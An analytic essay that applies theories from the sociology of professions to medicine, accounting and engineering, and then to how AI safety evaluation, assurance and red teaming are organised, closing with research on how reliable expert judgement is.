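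An occupation's jurisdiction is its accepted control over a kind of work. Several occupations may want the same work, so one can often gain only if another loses. Abbott gives a lot of attention to the struggle between social workers and psychiatrists, according to *The professions as an object of study* (2008).

Professions make their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. Champy (2018), in *What Are the Issues of Focusing on Irreducible Uncertainties in Professional Work?*, describes how fast Abbott expects each to respond to evidence that a treatment works. Colleagues see failures every day, so they take only two or three years to shift work to whoever does it best. The public takes ten to twenty years to notice this shift, and the law takes twenty to fifty. A profession can therefore keep work for decades after others become better at it. Abbott calls this ability professional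 power, but he expects it to run out eventually.

How much inference the work requires affects how well a profession can defend it. Work that requires too little becomes mechanical, and other people can copy it. If the work requires too much, the public sees only a long and uncertain chain of reasoning between the problem and the treatment, and may doubt that the professional knows what she is doing.

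When experts use a lot of inference to choose treatments, it is hard to prove that the treatments work, because few patients receive each one. Suppose a clinic sees 800 patients a year, half of whom would recover without treatment. If giving everyone the same treatment raises recovery to 60 percent, a standard trial needs about 390 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, so the clinic could finish the trial in a year. Now suppose an expert divides the patients into twenty equal groups and treats each group differently. With only 40 patients a year in each group, it would take nearly twenty years to test any one of her treatments in the same way.

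The clinic could instead assign patients at random to the expert or to a fixed treatment, and compare how many recover. That would test her judgement as a whole within a reasonable time, though it wouldn't show which of her twenty treatments helped. An evaluator can test the results of judgement without first writing the judgement down, so a profession that says its work is too individual to evaluate may be overstating the difficulty.

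The main weakness of Abbott's argument about inference is that it is easy to apply in hindsight. If an occupation loses its work to a rival, a sociologist can say that it had too little inference, and if the public stops believing in it, that it had too much. Neither Abbott nor Wilensky offers a way to measure the right amount in advance. The argument is probably most useful for describing two dangers that a profession has to avoid at the same time.

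Professions also settle disputes over work by sharing it. Kroezen and colleagues describe two such settlements from Abbott's theory. Under subordination, one profession directs another that does part of the work. Under intellectual jurisdiction, a profession keeps control of the knowledge and lets others practise. A profession can therefore hand over routine tasks while keeping the right to decide how they are done.

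### Why some experts choose rules

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts give up discretion and adopt fixed quantitative rules mainly when they are weak and outsiders distrust them. Experts with powerful critics can't simply appeal to their own judgement, as trusted experts can, so they need a procedure that appears to leave no room for favouritism.

Porter's example of secure experts is the British actuaries, who calculated whether life insurance companies could pay their future claims. In 1853, a parliamentary committee looked into badly run and fraudulent companies. A standard form of accounts, with fixed assumptions about interest and death rates, would have helped the public compare companies. The actuaries resisted this, telling the committee that a company's soundness depended on its particular circumstances and that only a skilled and honest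 actuary could judge it. They were excellent mathematicians and comfortable with numbers, but they objected to a rule that would let outsiders do without their opinion.

The US Army Corps of Engineers was in a weaker position. The Corps builds flood defences, dams and harbours, and in 1936 Congress authorised federal flood works on the condition that their benefits exceeded their costs. Politicians wanted projects in their districts, while railways and electricity companies opposed projects that would compete with them. The Corps also had rivals within the government, including the Bureau of Reclamation, which also built dams and counted their benefits in its own ways. In Porter's account, these conflicts pushed the Corps towards increasingly detailed rules for cost–benefit analysis. With such rules, an officer could reject a dam that a senator wanted by pointing to the calculation.

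Such rules still contain judgements, for example about how to value benefits that arrive years later. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year for fifty years. An analyst discounts the future benefits because people usually prefer money now to money later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are worth about $12.9 million today and the dam passes, but at 6 percent they are worth about $7.9 million and it fails. Once an agency has fixed the rate, no officer can change it to alter the result for one dam, but the agency's choice of rate still determines whether many dams pass.

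American accountants fall between the actuaries and the engineers. After the 1929 stock market crash, Congress created a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, with power over how companies reported their finances. Porter argues that accountants then standardised their methods largely to stop the regulator from doing it for them. In Abbott's terms, they gave up some inference to keep jurisdiction. Standardising also had a drawback. The public lets professionals police their own work because it assumes their shared knowledge limits what a competent member would do. If a rulebook sets the limits instead, an accountant can defend accounts that give investors a poor picture of the company by showing that they follow the rules.

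Porter's explanation fits these cases well, but so do others. The Corps had to choose among many projects competing for public money, so it needed a common measure whether or not anyone distrusted it. The actuaries worked for private companies that had no such need and had their own reasons for keeping their finances obscure. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of distrust.

Champy's surveys of public building competitions in France show experts coming to rely more on numbers without such an obvious threat. In the 1980s and early 1990s, juries discussed each architect's design at length and accepted that one design might work better while another looked better. By the early 2000s, a technical committee was measuring how far the floor areas in each design departed from the brief, and the juries' discussions had become shorter. Some chairmen reminded their juries to be as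 objective as possible. Champy attributes the change to a general belief that good decisions are objective. That belief may well have grown out of distrust elsewhere, but it spread to the architects without anyone attacking them.

If Porter is even partly right, the line between rules and judgement depends on both the work and how secure the experts are. The actuaries' calculations were no more mysterious than the engineers', and either could have been standardised. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an occupation's work suits rules from how many it has written down, because a secure occupation may have avoided writing them and a weak one may have written them under pressure.

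### Doctors and nurses argue over prescribing

Kroezen and colleagues looked for this kind of manoeuvring in a Dutch dispute over whether nurses should be allowed to prescribe medicines. They interviewed representatives of 13 organisations, including associations of doctors and nurses, and analysed 34 documents from about the previous ten years. They sorted each side's arguments by the kind of knowledge that prescribing was supposed to need.

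| Who made the claim | What they claimed | Kind of knowledge | What the claim would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Nurses already prescribe every day, although the law forbids it | Technical | A legal right, but little status |
| Nurses | Nurses know their patients better and are the real experts on adjusting insulin | Indeterminate | Higher status |
| Doctors, at first | Only doctors can diagnose and foresee how medicines interact | Indeterminate | Full control of prescribing |
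| Doctors, later | Nurses can handle routine cases under protocols that doctors help to write | Technical | Control of the knowledge behind prescribing |

The nurses' most practical argument weakened their claim to status, because it implied that a person could learn this part of prescribing without a doctor's training. The doctors shifted their argument when change began to look inevitable. They had described prescribing as a matter of broad medical insight, but they were now willing to share a part that a nurse could do from measured values and written rules. The protocols would let them keep what Abbott calls intellectual jurisdiction.

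The eventual law was roughly in line with these arguments. From January 2012, nurse specialists with a master's degree could prescribe within their field for a five-year trial period. Three groups of registered nurses, who worked in diabetes, lung disease and cancer, were to get a narrower right to prescribe a limited number of medicines under set protocols, and only after a doctor had made the diagnosis.

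This is fairly good evidence that professions describe the same work differently as their interests change. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions were false, because Kroezen and colleagues deliberately did not check their accuracy. The doctors' later position could even have been more honest, since routine prescribing for diabetes may need less judgement than prescribing for someone with five illnesses. On that view, they first defended all prescribing as if it were the hardest part, and the dispute forced them to say which part was hard.

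### Dengue guidelines in a Malaysian hospital

The Dutch study shows what organisations say in public. *Using clinical practice guidelines to manage dengue* (Wharton-Smith, Green and colleagues, 2019) instead reports the views of doctors training as specialists at a large hospital in Malaysia. The researchers held six focus groups with 54 doctors and interviewed another 14 individually. They wanted to find out why dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, was killing as many people as before even though most doctors knew the official guidelines. The study doesn't cite Jamous and Peloille or Abbott, so it was not an attempt to support either theory.

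The hardest part of treating severe dengue is deciding how much fluid to give. Too little can leave a patient in shock, and too much can also kill. Guidelines from the World Health Organization and the Malaysian health ministry include a step-by-step procedure, which doctors have to adjust to each patient's weight and vital signs.

The doctors gave good reasons for not following the procedure rigidly. It had little detail on some patients, including pregnant women, elderly people and those with heart disease or kidney failure. Some patients did not have the usual pattern of symptoms. Several doctors also needed experience to use the procedure, saying they understood the steps properly only after they had seen severe cases and learned why fluid leaks out of the blood vessels.

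But the doctors also cared about how following a procedure made them look. They used "clinical" as praise for an approach based on touch, instinct and individual judgement, which they contrasted with going through the steps. A doctor in the second year of the programme said that they were "at doctor level already" and that anyone could learn the guidelines for an exam. Wharton-Smith and colleagues conclude that following a protocol can undermine a doctor's claim to expertise, especially if the doctor is junior and the claim is still insecure. Doctors in the fourth and final year were more willing to admit uncertainty, perhaps because they had less to prove.

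So the same doctors gave evidence both that dengue care needs judgement and that doctors benefit from saying it does. Jamous and Peloille's theory predicts the benefit but doesn't rule out the need for judgement.

The study also gives a reason to be suspicious of simple rules. Many of the doctors had previously worked at hospitals with local "guidelines" that prescribed much the same fluids for everyone. At one hospital, almost every patient got the same high rate in the first hour and then the same series of reductions. None of the doctors reported unease about these regimes at the time, and they saw the problem only after better training. Wharton-Smith and colleagues suggest that busy hospitals may have used fixed regimes to get through their patients faster. An occupation or its employer can therefore make work more mechanical than it should be.

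The study covers only one hospital, relies on what doctors said about their own practice, and did not compare patients of doctors who followed the guidelines with patients of those who didn't. It therefore can't show how often departing from the guidelines helped.

Mannion and Exworthy (2017), in *(Re) Making the Procrustean Bed?*, report that clinicians follow official guidelines in only about half of cases. British general practitioners rarely look them up, and rely more on habits built up through training, experience and conversations with colleagues. The paper also describes research on patient safety in which managers favoured adherence to guidelines, while doctors defended professional judgement and accepted some uncertainty. Managers, like doctors, have an interest in this dispute. Standard procedures make it easier for them to compare and control what doctors do, which gives them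 a reason to believe that such procedures work.

### Work that is uncertain whoever benefits

Champy thinks that theories like Abbott's focus too much on how professionals use uncertainty and too little on the uncertainty itself. In an editorial, *Complexity, Routines, and Reflexivity in Professional Work* (2018), he criticises Abbott for treating inference mainly as a way to strengthen a jurisdiction and paying little attention to professionals' need for it to do their jobs. A patient's body, for example, would be complicated and different from other bodies even if doctors gained no money or status from it.

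For work of this kind, Champy borrows Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to act well when neither rules nor science can settle what to do. In his view, professionals should still use all the knowledge they have, including science, and then accept that some of the remaining decision is a bet. He calls occupations that often need practical wisdom "prudential", and his examples include medicine, social work, teaching, policing and architecture.

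Champy also argues that Abbott's account doesn't explain why anyone would pass a law to protect a profession that the workplace and the public have already recognised as the most effective. Many craftsmen keep their customers without legal protection, and a law that arrives decades later may preserve an arrangement that has stopped working. Champy argues that protection makes sense mainly when clients can't easily tell good work from bad, which is most likely when the work depends on judgement. On this view, legislators protect some occupations because their work is uncertain, and members did not have to invent that uncertainty to win protection.

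His main evidence is the history of American medicine, which he takes from the sociologist Paul Starr. Doctors won their first legal protections in the late nineteenth century, when medical science could cure very little and many doctors openly doubted their own treatments. Medical schools of the time valued bedside experience, and the programme Johns Hopkins University introduced in 1893 gave two of its four years to practical work with patients. Doctors began to present medicine as applied science only later, after scientific advances had greatly improved their treatments.

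This history is evidence against the idea that professions win protection by proving that they are effective. It is much weaker evidence that the doctors' uncertainty was innocent, because Jamous and Peloille would expect an occupation with little science to stress experience and talent, having nothing else to stress. Champy's other historical example is also awkward for him. In 1915, the educator Abraham Flexner argued that social work lacked the basic attributes of a profession. Mary Richmond, a leading social worker, replied in a 1922 book that social workers handle complicated cases, no two of which are alike. Champy accepts that social work still failed to gain recognition as a profession, so complexity evidently isn't enough. Wilensky's warning about vague knowledge may explain why.

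Champy makes a stronger point about professionals who promise too much objectivity. If doctors say that their decisions follow from science, the public will treat every bad outcome as a mistake. He gives the example of psychiatrists blamed for releasing a patient who later becomes violent. Even a psychiatrist who judged the risk as well as anyone could will sometimes release such a patient. Suppose she releases 200 patients, each with a true 1 percent chance of committing a violent act. The chance that at least one does is about 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200). Critics who look only at that case will think she failed. A fair reviewer would ask whether her risk estimates were reasonable across all 200, which is a question about the accuracy of clinical judgement that sociology can't answer.

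In his editorial, Champy accepts that professionals often misuse their autonomy, and that a rule against discrimination or a requirement to obtain a patient's consent can improve their work. He suggests judging each rule by asking whether the people who wrote it knew the cases it would cover, whether anyone tried it out first, and whether professionals may depart from it if they give reasons that someone then checks. These questions are more useful than a general argument for or against rules.

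Schools can test practical wisdom to some extent. Multiple-choice exams teach medical students that each case has one right answer. The script concordance test, designed at the University of Montreal, instead gives credit for an answer according to how many members of an expert panel chose it. Suppose ten of fifteen experts would order a scan and five would wait. Under the usual scoring, a student who orders the scan gets full credit and one who waits gets half. The procedure is fixed, but the answer key keeps the experts' disagreement. A high score can show that a student judges as the panel does, but the test doesn't check whether the panel judges well.

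### A property of the task or a claim by the expert?

Indeterminacy may be a property of the task, meaning that no one could write a rule that works as well as an expert's judgement. Or it may be a claim that experts make because their income and status depend on it. Champy emphasises the first reading, while Jamous and Peloille emphasise the second. Abbott allows for both, since he thinks that a task's objective features limit what its practitioners can say about it.

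Both readings can be true. A claim isn't false just because doctors gain from it, but even if some cases are very hard, that doesn't justify a monopoly over the easy ones. In the Dutch dispute, doctors first claimed all prescribing for themselves, although their reasons applied mostly to patients who have several illnesses and take several medicines.

Comparing how a rule and an expert perform on the same kinds of cases can show how far a claim goes beyond the task. Suppose a clinic has 900 ordinary patients and 100 complicated ones. A written protocol succeeds with 90 percent of the ordinary patients and 50 percent of the complicated ones, while an expert succeeds with 90 percent and 70 percent. Overall, the protocol succeeds with 860 patients and the expert with 880. An administrator who looks only at the totals might think that the expert adds almost nothing, and so miss her 20-point advantage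 with complicated patients. The expert might describe her most difficult patients and conclude that no protocol could replace her, even though the protocol does as well as she does with the 900 ordinary patients.

The clinic could use the protocol for ordinary patients and save the expert for complicated ones. This would match the expert's 880 successes with a tenth of her time, provided that someone sorts the patients correctly. If 40 of the 100 complicated patients are mistaken for ordinary ones, the clinic loses about eight successes. Sorting may require experience. One of the Malaysian doctors recalled patients who looked nothing like typical dengue cases, and the hospital identified them only because somebody decided to order a test. The Dutch rule that a doctor must diagnose before certain nurses prescribe can protect patients for this reason, and it also keeps doctors in charge.

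When nobody can make such a comparison, an outsider has only indirect clues. An occupation's claim that its work cannot be reduced to rules is suspicious if it says so when a rival wants to take over the work, but writes rules when it needs to delegate the same work to assistants. The claim deserves more trust if people who gain nothing from it agree, or if experts can say which cases the rules handle badly and why. The Malaysian doctors did this when they listed the groups of patients that the dengue guidelines barely covered. None of these clues is conclusive, because honest experts may also change their minds or struggle to explain what they know.

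In *The Sociology of Prudential Activities*, Champy argues that members of prudential occupations have to deliberate about the goals of their work as well as the means. Architects weigh beauty against cost and use, and doctors weigh a longer life against comfort and dignity. He uses such debates to identify prudential occupations. But even when a profession is right that no rule settles a question about goals, it may have no special claim to answer it. If doctors disagree about how much comfort is worth a month of life, it doesn't follow that a doctor should decide. A doctor knows more than her patient about what a treatment will probably do, but the patient usually knows more about which outcome he would prefer.

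## Does that explanation fit AI safety evaluation?

Nobody appears to have applied Jamous and Peloille's ratio of indeterminacy to technicality to AI evaluation. The three predictions below are therefore inferences from their theory and from those of Abbott and Porter. If the theories fit, evaluators would pass a task to software, contractors or newcomers once someone had written rules for it. People who kept the tasks that had no written rules would gain authority. Outsiders who distrusted the evaluators would ask for more numbers.

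A simpler explanation is that the science is young. Many tasks may have no written rules because nobody has worked them out yet, rather than because an occupation is protecting its interests.

### Who evaluates AI systems

AI companies, government institutes, non-profits such as METR and private firms all employ evaluators. The institutes' roles vary. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American institute planned to develop tests and benchmarks, while Japan's was to examine evaluation methods and create standards.

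The number of private firms depends on the definition. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in Britain's market for AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. It estimates that they employ 12,500 people. But *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports that only around 80 of them specialise in assurance. Assurance also includes bias audits of hiring software, so probably few of the 12,500 people have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

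Many people who work on the most serious risks share a culture. It began to form in the early 2000s out of overlapping communities interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). Members meet through web forums and career advice, and they develop their ideas through forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Such a culture can teach newcomers what counts as a good argument, much as professional training does. But it has no register where outsiders can look up its members, and evaluators at separate organisations may share assumptions about which harms matter.

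### Does routine work pass to software and newcomers?

Some of it clearly does. MLCommons, for example, paid suppliers to write AILuminate's prompts and uses model graders to score most of the responses.

Red teaming is partly going the same way. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design, build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful output. The makers of such a dataset exercise judgement at an earlier stage, when they decide what counts as harm and which prompts to include. Interviewees' academic backgrounds influenced whether they treated the work as exploration or as classification, and their ideas of risk tended to leave out the context of use and the particular user.

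The evidence about newcomers is harder to interpret. The red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed in China were 20 to 35 years old, with an average age of 26, and included outsourced workers and interns on government projects. We would expect this under the theory if red teaming has become routine, but we would also expect it in any new field, where young people do the difficult work too. A fair test would compare the experience of people who run fixed tests with that of people who design them, which the study did not do.

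Novices have also done open-ended work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists several studies of manual red teaming, some of which recruited crowdworkers or the general public, while others recruited security or subject experts.

Software complicates the prediction further, because indeterminacy may protect AI evaluators much less than it protected French doctors. When Jamous and Peloille wrote, an occupation could usually keep its work until someone turned it into rules that others could follow. But a language model can imitate a reviewer without anybody writing down how the reviewer thinks, so software takes on some tasks that nobody has made routine, as well as routine ones. OpenAI, for instance, had AI agents look for broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, although its agents and engineers disagreed about many of the cases.

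### Do the people who keep the judgement gain authority?

If judgement brings authority, the people who write the hardest test questions should be gaining it. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a theoretical model and data on pay to argue that such people are scarce and that AI measurement increasingly depends on them.

In the model, a system's benchmark score is

s = q + ξ + ε/B

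where q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (for example from leaked answers), ε is random error and B is the benchmark's validity. If validity halves, the random part of the error doubles and its variance quadruples. Validity depends on having questions about as hard as the best models can manage. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. They conclude that keeping a benchmark valid becomes more expensive as models improve. They also conclude that private producers will invest too little, because other people get much of the benefit. Both conclusions are theoretical, and the paper does not measure what hard questions cost to write. Its claim that only about the top 1 percent of professionals can write them is also an assumption.

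The pay data come from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems, and cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. The gap suggests that difficult evaluation work pays more. The average premium is less informative, because people who would earn less on the platform have little reason to join it. The data also do not report safety evaluators or benchmark writers separately.

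Higher pay does not necessarily give experts more authority. A doctor on such a platform may earn 40 percent more for writing a hard question and still have no say in how a company uses the result. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations mostly limited subject experts to collecting data and rarely involved them in design. The 16 Anthropic employees who judged Claude Opus 4.6 did not make the final decision either.

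Control of infrastructure may matter as much as judgement. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined documents on twelve African evaluation projects and on three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. They distinguished control over an evaluation's design from control over its infrastructure, meaning computing power, data, funding and access to models. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

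Staff at Kenya's institute, for example, began by annotating data for the joint tests. By the 2025 exercise on AI agents, they were building new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which takes much more judgement. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led that exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. In all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models.

This counts against a simple version of the prediction, since Kenya took on work that was less routine without gaining comparable authority. A defender of the theory could reply that the leading institutes made the most important judgements, which were about the framework, such as which harms to count and how to score them. Because these institutes controlled both the framework and the equipment, the joint tests can't show which gave them their authority. The documents may also omit some of what Kenya's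 staff did.

### Does distrust raise the demand for numbers?

Porter's theory fits better here, at least in Britain. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The researchers warned that oversight of AI in public services still depends heavily on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, and called for standardised measurement and stronger independent scrutiny.

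Industry wants common measures too. The British technology trade association techUK writes in *One year on* (2026) that assurance claims are hard to verify or compare without common benchmarks and metrics. Investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for evidence that someone has checked an AI system. Distrust could explain this demand, but so could the ordinary difficulty of comparing suppliers. The same doubt applies to distrust as an explanation for what Porter's engineers did.

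People who distrust AI companies also ask for better expert judges. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends accrediting auditors at several levels, with endorsements in specialties such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Demand for numbers can rise much faster than anyone can produce good ones. When no valid test exists, accrediting auditors makes sense, because outsiders could compare scores but would learn little from them about safety.

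Companies may also respond to outside pressure by putting numbers on opinions. Anthropic reported the result of its staff survey as 0 out of 16, which looks more exact than the underlying judgements were. Outside pressure may explain this, but a count is also a natural way to summarise a survey. To tell which explanation is right, someone would need to compare how companies reported similar judgements before and after outsiders began to doubt them.

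### Is AI evaluation a profession?

Members of an established profession usually complete recognised training, meet entry requirements, follow a code of conduct and belong to an association that can discipline them. AI evaluation has few of these features, and evaluators don't yet agree on what the work includes.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience in assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should establish whether claims about AI systems are trustworthy, and that it requires technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, which they thought a team could cover better than one generalist. But they did not describe a coherent set of activities that make up the work. Several with backgrounds in fields such as finance wanted to reserve "audit" for a precisely defined examination, while others used it as shorthand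 with clients. Abbott would call this a dispute over jurisdiction, though "audit" does have a specific regulatory meaning in finance.

The UK government decided in September 2025 to help build a profession of AI assessors. It considered certifying individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals, partly because certifying a process might suggest that experts agree on how to do it when they don't. But it thought a regulated body and a professional standard might be premature even for individuals. It proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to identify the information assessors need from their clients. Certification would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

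The consortium launched nine months later, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported on 9 June. Its initial term is one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. In September, techUK described the code and the skills framework as still under way. Its *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, published around the end of November, still described the consortium's work on the profession as in progress. Meanwhile, the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for Britain's measurement standards, had launched a Centre for AI Measurement.

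| Feature of a profession | State of AI assurance in Britain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Some courses exist, but it is unclear which combination of skills assessors need | UK government |
| Entry requirements | Some certificates exist, but as of 2025 none came from an issuer accredited by the national accreditation service | UK government |
| Code of conduct | The consortium is drafting a voluntary code | techUK |
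| Association | No professional body sets and upholds standards | techUK |
| Discipline | Without such a body, nobody can expel an incompetent assessor from the profession | Inference from the row above |

AI assurance is not yet a profession in the usual sense, and specialised safety testing has even less of a separate identity. Evaluators may belong to other professions and be accountable to them, but a client can't assume this.

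Existing professional bodies are already competing to shape the new AI assurance profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the government published its plan, and it now leads the consortium. In September 2026 its deputy president said that the AI industry needed to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, discusses whether data scientists, lawyers, ethicists and others might join a single "Chartered Institute of AI Assurance".

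The consortium's founding members include the national accreditation service, the British Standards Institution and the Chartered Quality Institute. They know a lot about vetting assessors, and some would probably gain work from a new vetting system. The founding members do not include METR, the AI Security Institute or any developer of frontier models. The consortium might therefore produce a sensible code for commercial assurance with little guidance on how to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

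### Guarded territory or young science?

The best evidence for the young-science explanation is that evaluators often ask for rules, which people who wanted to keep their work mysterious would be unlikely to do. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, as saying that she always has to work out with the client what "good" means. She would prefer standards that let people begin testing without starting from scratch. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, wants common benchmarks or tightly scoped tests because firms can't otherwise compare their results.

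But the same evaluators also want to certify who is competent, and Brown would build accreditation first. He has a good reason, since clients can't tell which firms can do the work, but accreditation would also make it harder for new firms to compete with his. Because standards for tests make evaluators easier to replace and licences for people do the opposite, someone who asks for both might be public-spirited, self-interested or a bit of each. Fathom itself campaigns for these institutions.

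*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper presented at the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people, money and prestige. According to its abstract, the field's ambiguity lets these groups work together without first agreeing on what AI safety expertise is, and is not a sign of immaturity or deception. The paper draws on a sample of safety experiments, a map of who publishes with whom, and job advertisements, but the abstract gives no sample sizes or detailed results, so it is hard to judge how well the evidence supports this account. If the account is right, parts of the work could stay vague even after the science matures, and no single occupation would be to blame.

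Employers may also benefit from expert judgement more than evaluators do. A company that bases release decisions on its own staff's judgement keeps more freedom to choose than one that follows a published rule, because outsiders can point out when it breaks the rule. Theories about doctors defending their independence from administrators don't fit AI safety evaluation very well, because here employers may be the ones who prefer judgement.

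One way to tell the explanations apart is to look at what evaluators keep secret. Benchmark makers have a good reason to hide questions that are still in use. Esposito and Zhang argue that benchmark makers should still publish their methods, their question writers' credentials and their checks for leaks. Benchmark makers may sometimes need to hide part of a method too, as with AILuminate's evaluator. But if evaluators routinely withheld information that could not help anyone cheat, that would suggest they were protecting their own territory.

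A stronger test would be whether people adopt a written rule after someone shows that it works as well as an expert. Suppose researchers found twenty such rules, and the affected experts decided whether to adopt ten of them while outsiders decided on the other ten. If each group adopted eight within two years, missing science would look like the main obstacle. If the outsiders adopted eight and the experts only two, the experts' self-interest would look more likely. The researchers would still have to ask the experts why they refused, because some may have noticed cases where the rule fails.

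## How reliable is expert judgement, and what makes it more reliable?

Experts may keep a task to themselves for good or selfish reasons, but either way it matters how well they do it. Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas since at least the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which human judges and simple statistical models predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or violence. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists. The models used only part of the information the judges had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

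Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate than the clinicians in 63 studies (46 percent), neither was better in 65 (48 percent), and the clinicians were more accurate in 8 (6 percent). The clinicians therefore at least tied in slightly more than half of the studies, although people often summarise the result as "formulas beat experts". Where the two tie, the formula is still the better choice if it is cheaper to use.

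One reason for these results is that experts are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. Since the formula was derived entirely from that clinician's judgements, its main advantage was that it classified similar patients the same way.

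Inconsistency can make expert judgement less accurate. Suppose a clinician's formula has a correlation of 0.5 with the true outcomes, and the clinician's own ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the formula. If the rest of the variation in the ratings is random, their correlation with the outcomes is only 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8). Averaging several experts' ratings removes some of this randomness, since the mean of four independent ratings has half the standard deviation of a single rating. But it doesn't remove errors that the experts share, a concern in AI safety because many evaluators learned from the same papers and web forums.

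Meehl's results are a good reason to distrust unaided judgement about AI, but AI developers would struggle to build a formula to replace their assessors. Kahneman and Klein say that a good formula needs an adequate list of variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, many similar past cases, benefits that justify its cost, and conditions that won't soon make it obsolete. Banks can meet these requirements when they decide on personal loans, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers. Someone who wants to predict AI catastrophes has no past cases to use, and the models change within months.

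### When does experience produce skill?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuition is often wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition was impressively good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, concluding that people can develop reliable intuition if their environment is regular enough to contain useful clues and they get enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

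Klein gives the example of nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they had noticed, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones had infections. By contrast, people who pick individual stocks have almost no reliable clues to learn from, because the price already reflects public information.

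An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as sure about each new candidate.

The table below applies the two conditions to some judgements about frontier AI. The entries are rough inferences because nobody seems to have measured them.

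| Judgement | Is there a regular pattern to learn? | When does the expert learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack gets past a model's safeguards | Yes | Within minutes |
| Whether better prompts would raise a test score | Mostly | Within days |
| How next year's models will score on a test | Partly | Within a year or so |
| Whether a model could do a junior researcher's job | Unclear | After months, and people may dispute the answer |
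| How much more crime a model will cause | Partly | After years, from incomplete reports |
| Whether an AI system will escape human control | Unknown | Possibly never |

Experienced red teamers could become very good at finding attacks, but there is much less reason to expect anyone to become good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose each release of a powerful model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. An expert who approved 30 releases would have about a 74 percent chance of never seeing a disaster (0.99^30). Her clean record would be weak evidence of good judgement, because someone who approved every model without examining it would probably have the same record.

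Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for situations that teach people the wrong lesson. Their example is a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A developer could make a similar mistake if it decided a model was safe and then monitored it less closely. It would find fewer problems and might take this as confirmation.

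Skill at one task may not extend to a related one. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Financial auditors, for instance, may be good at checking how much money customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A security expert who can tell at a glance that a piece of malware will work may have no special ability to predict how many criminals would use it.

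Writers can easily be too generous about which fields meet the conditions for reliable expert judgement. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) use Kahneman and Klein's work to argue that evaluating AI requires experts, and they include intelligence analysis among the fields that arguably qualify. But Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that put intelligence analysts among the professionals who perform poorly, along with stockbrokers and court judges. Both claims could be true of different parts of an analyst's job, so an assessor's job title is a fairly weak guide to how far to trust a particular judgement.

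### Fixed factors with a free conclusion

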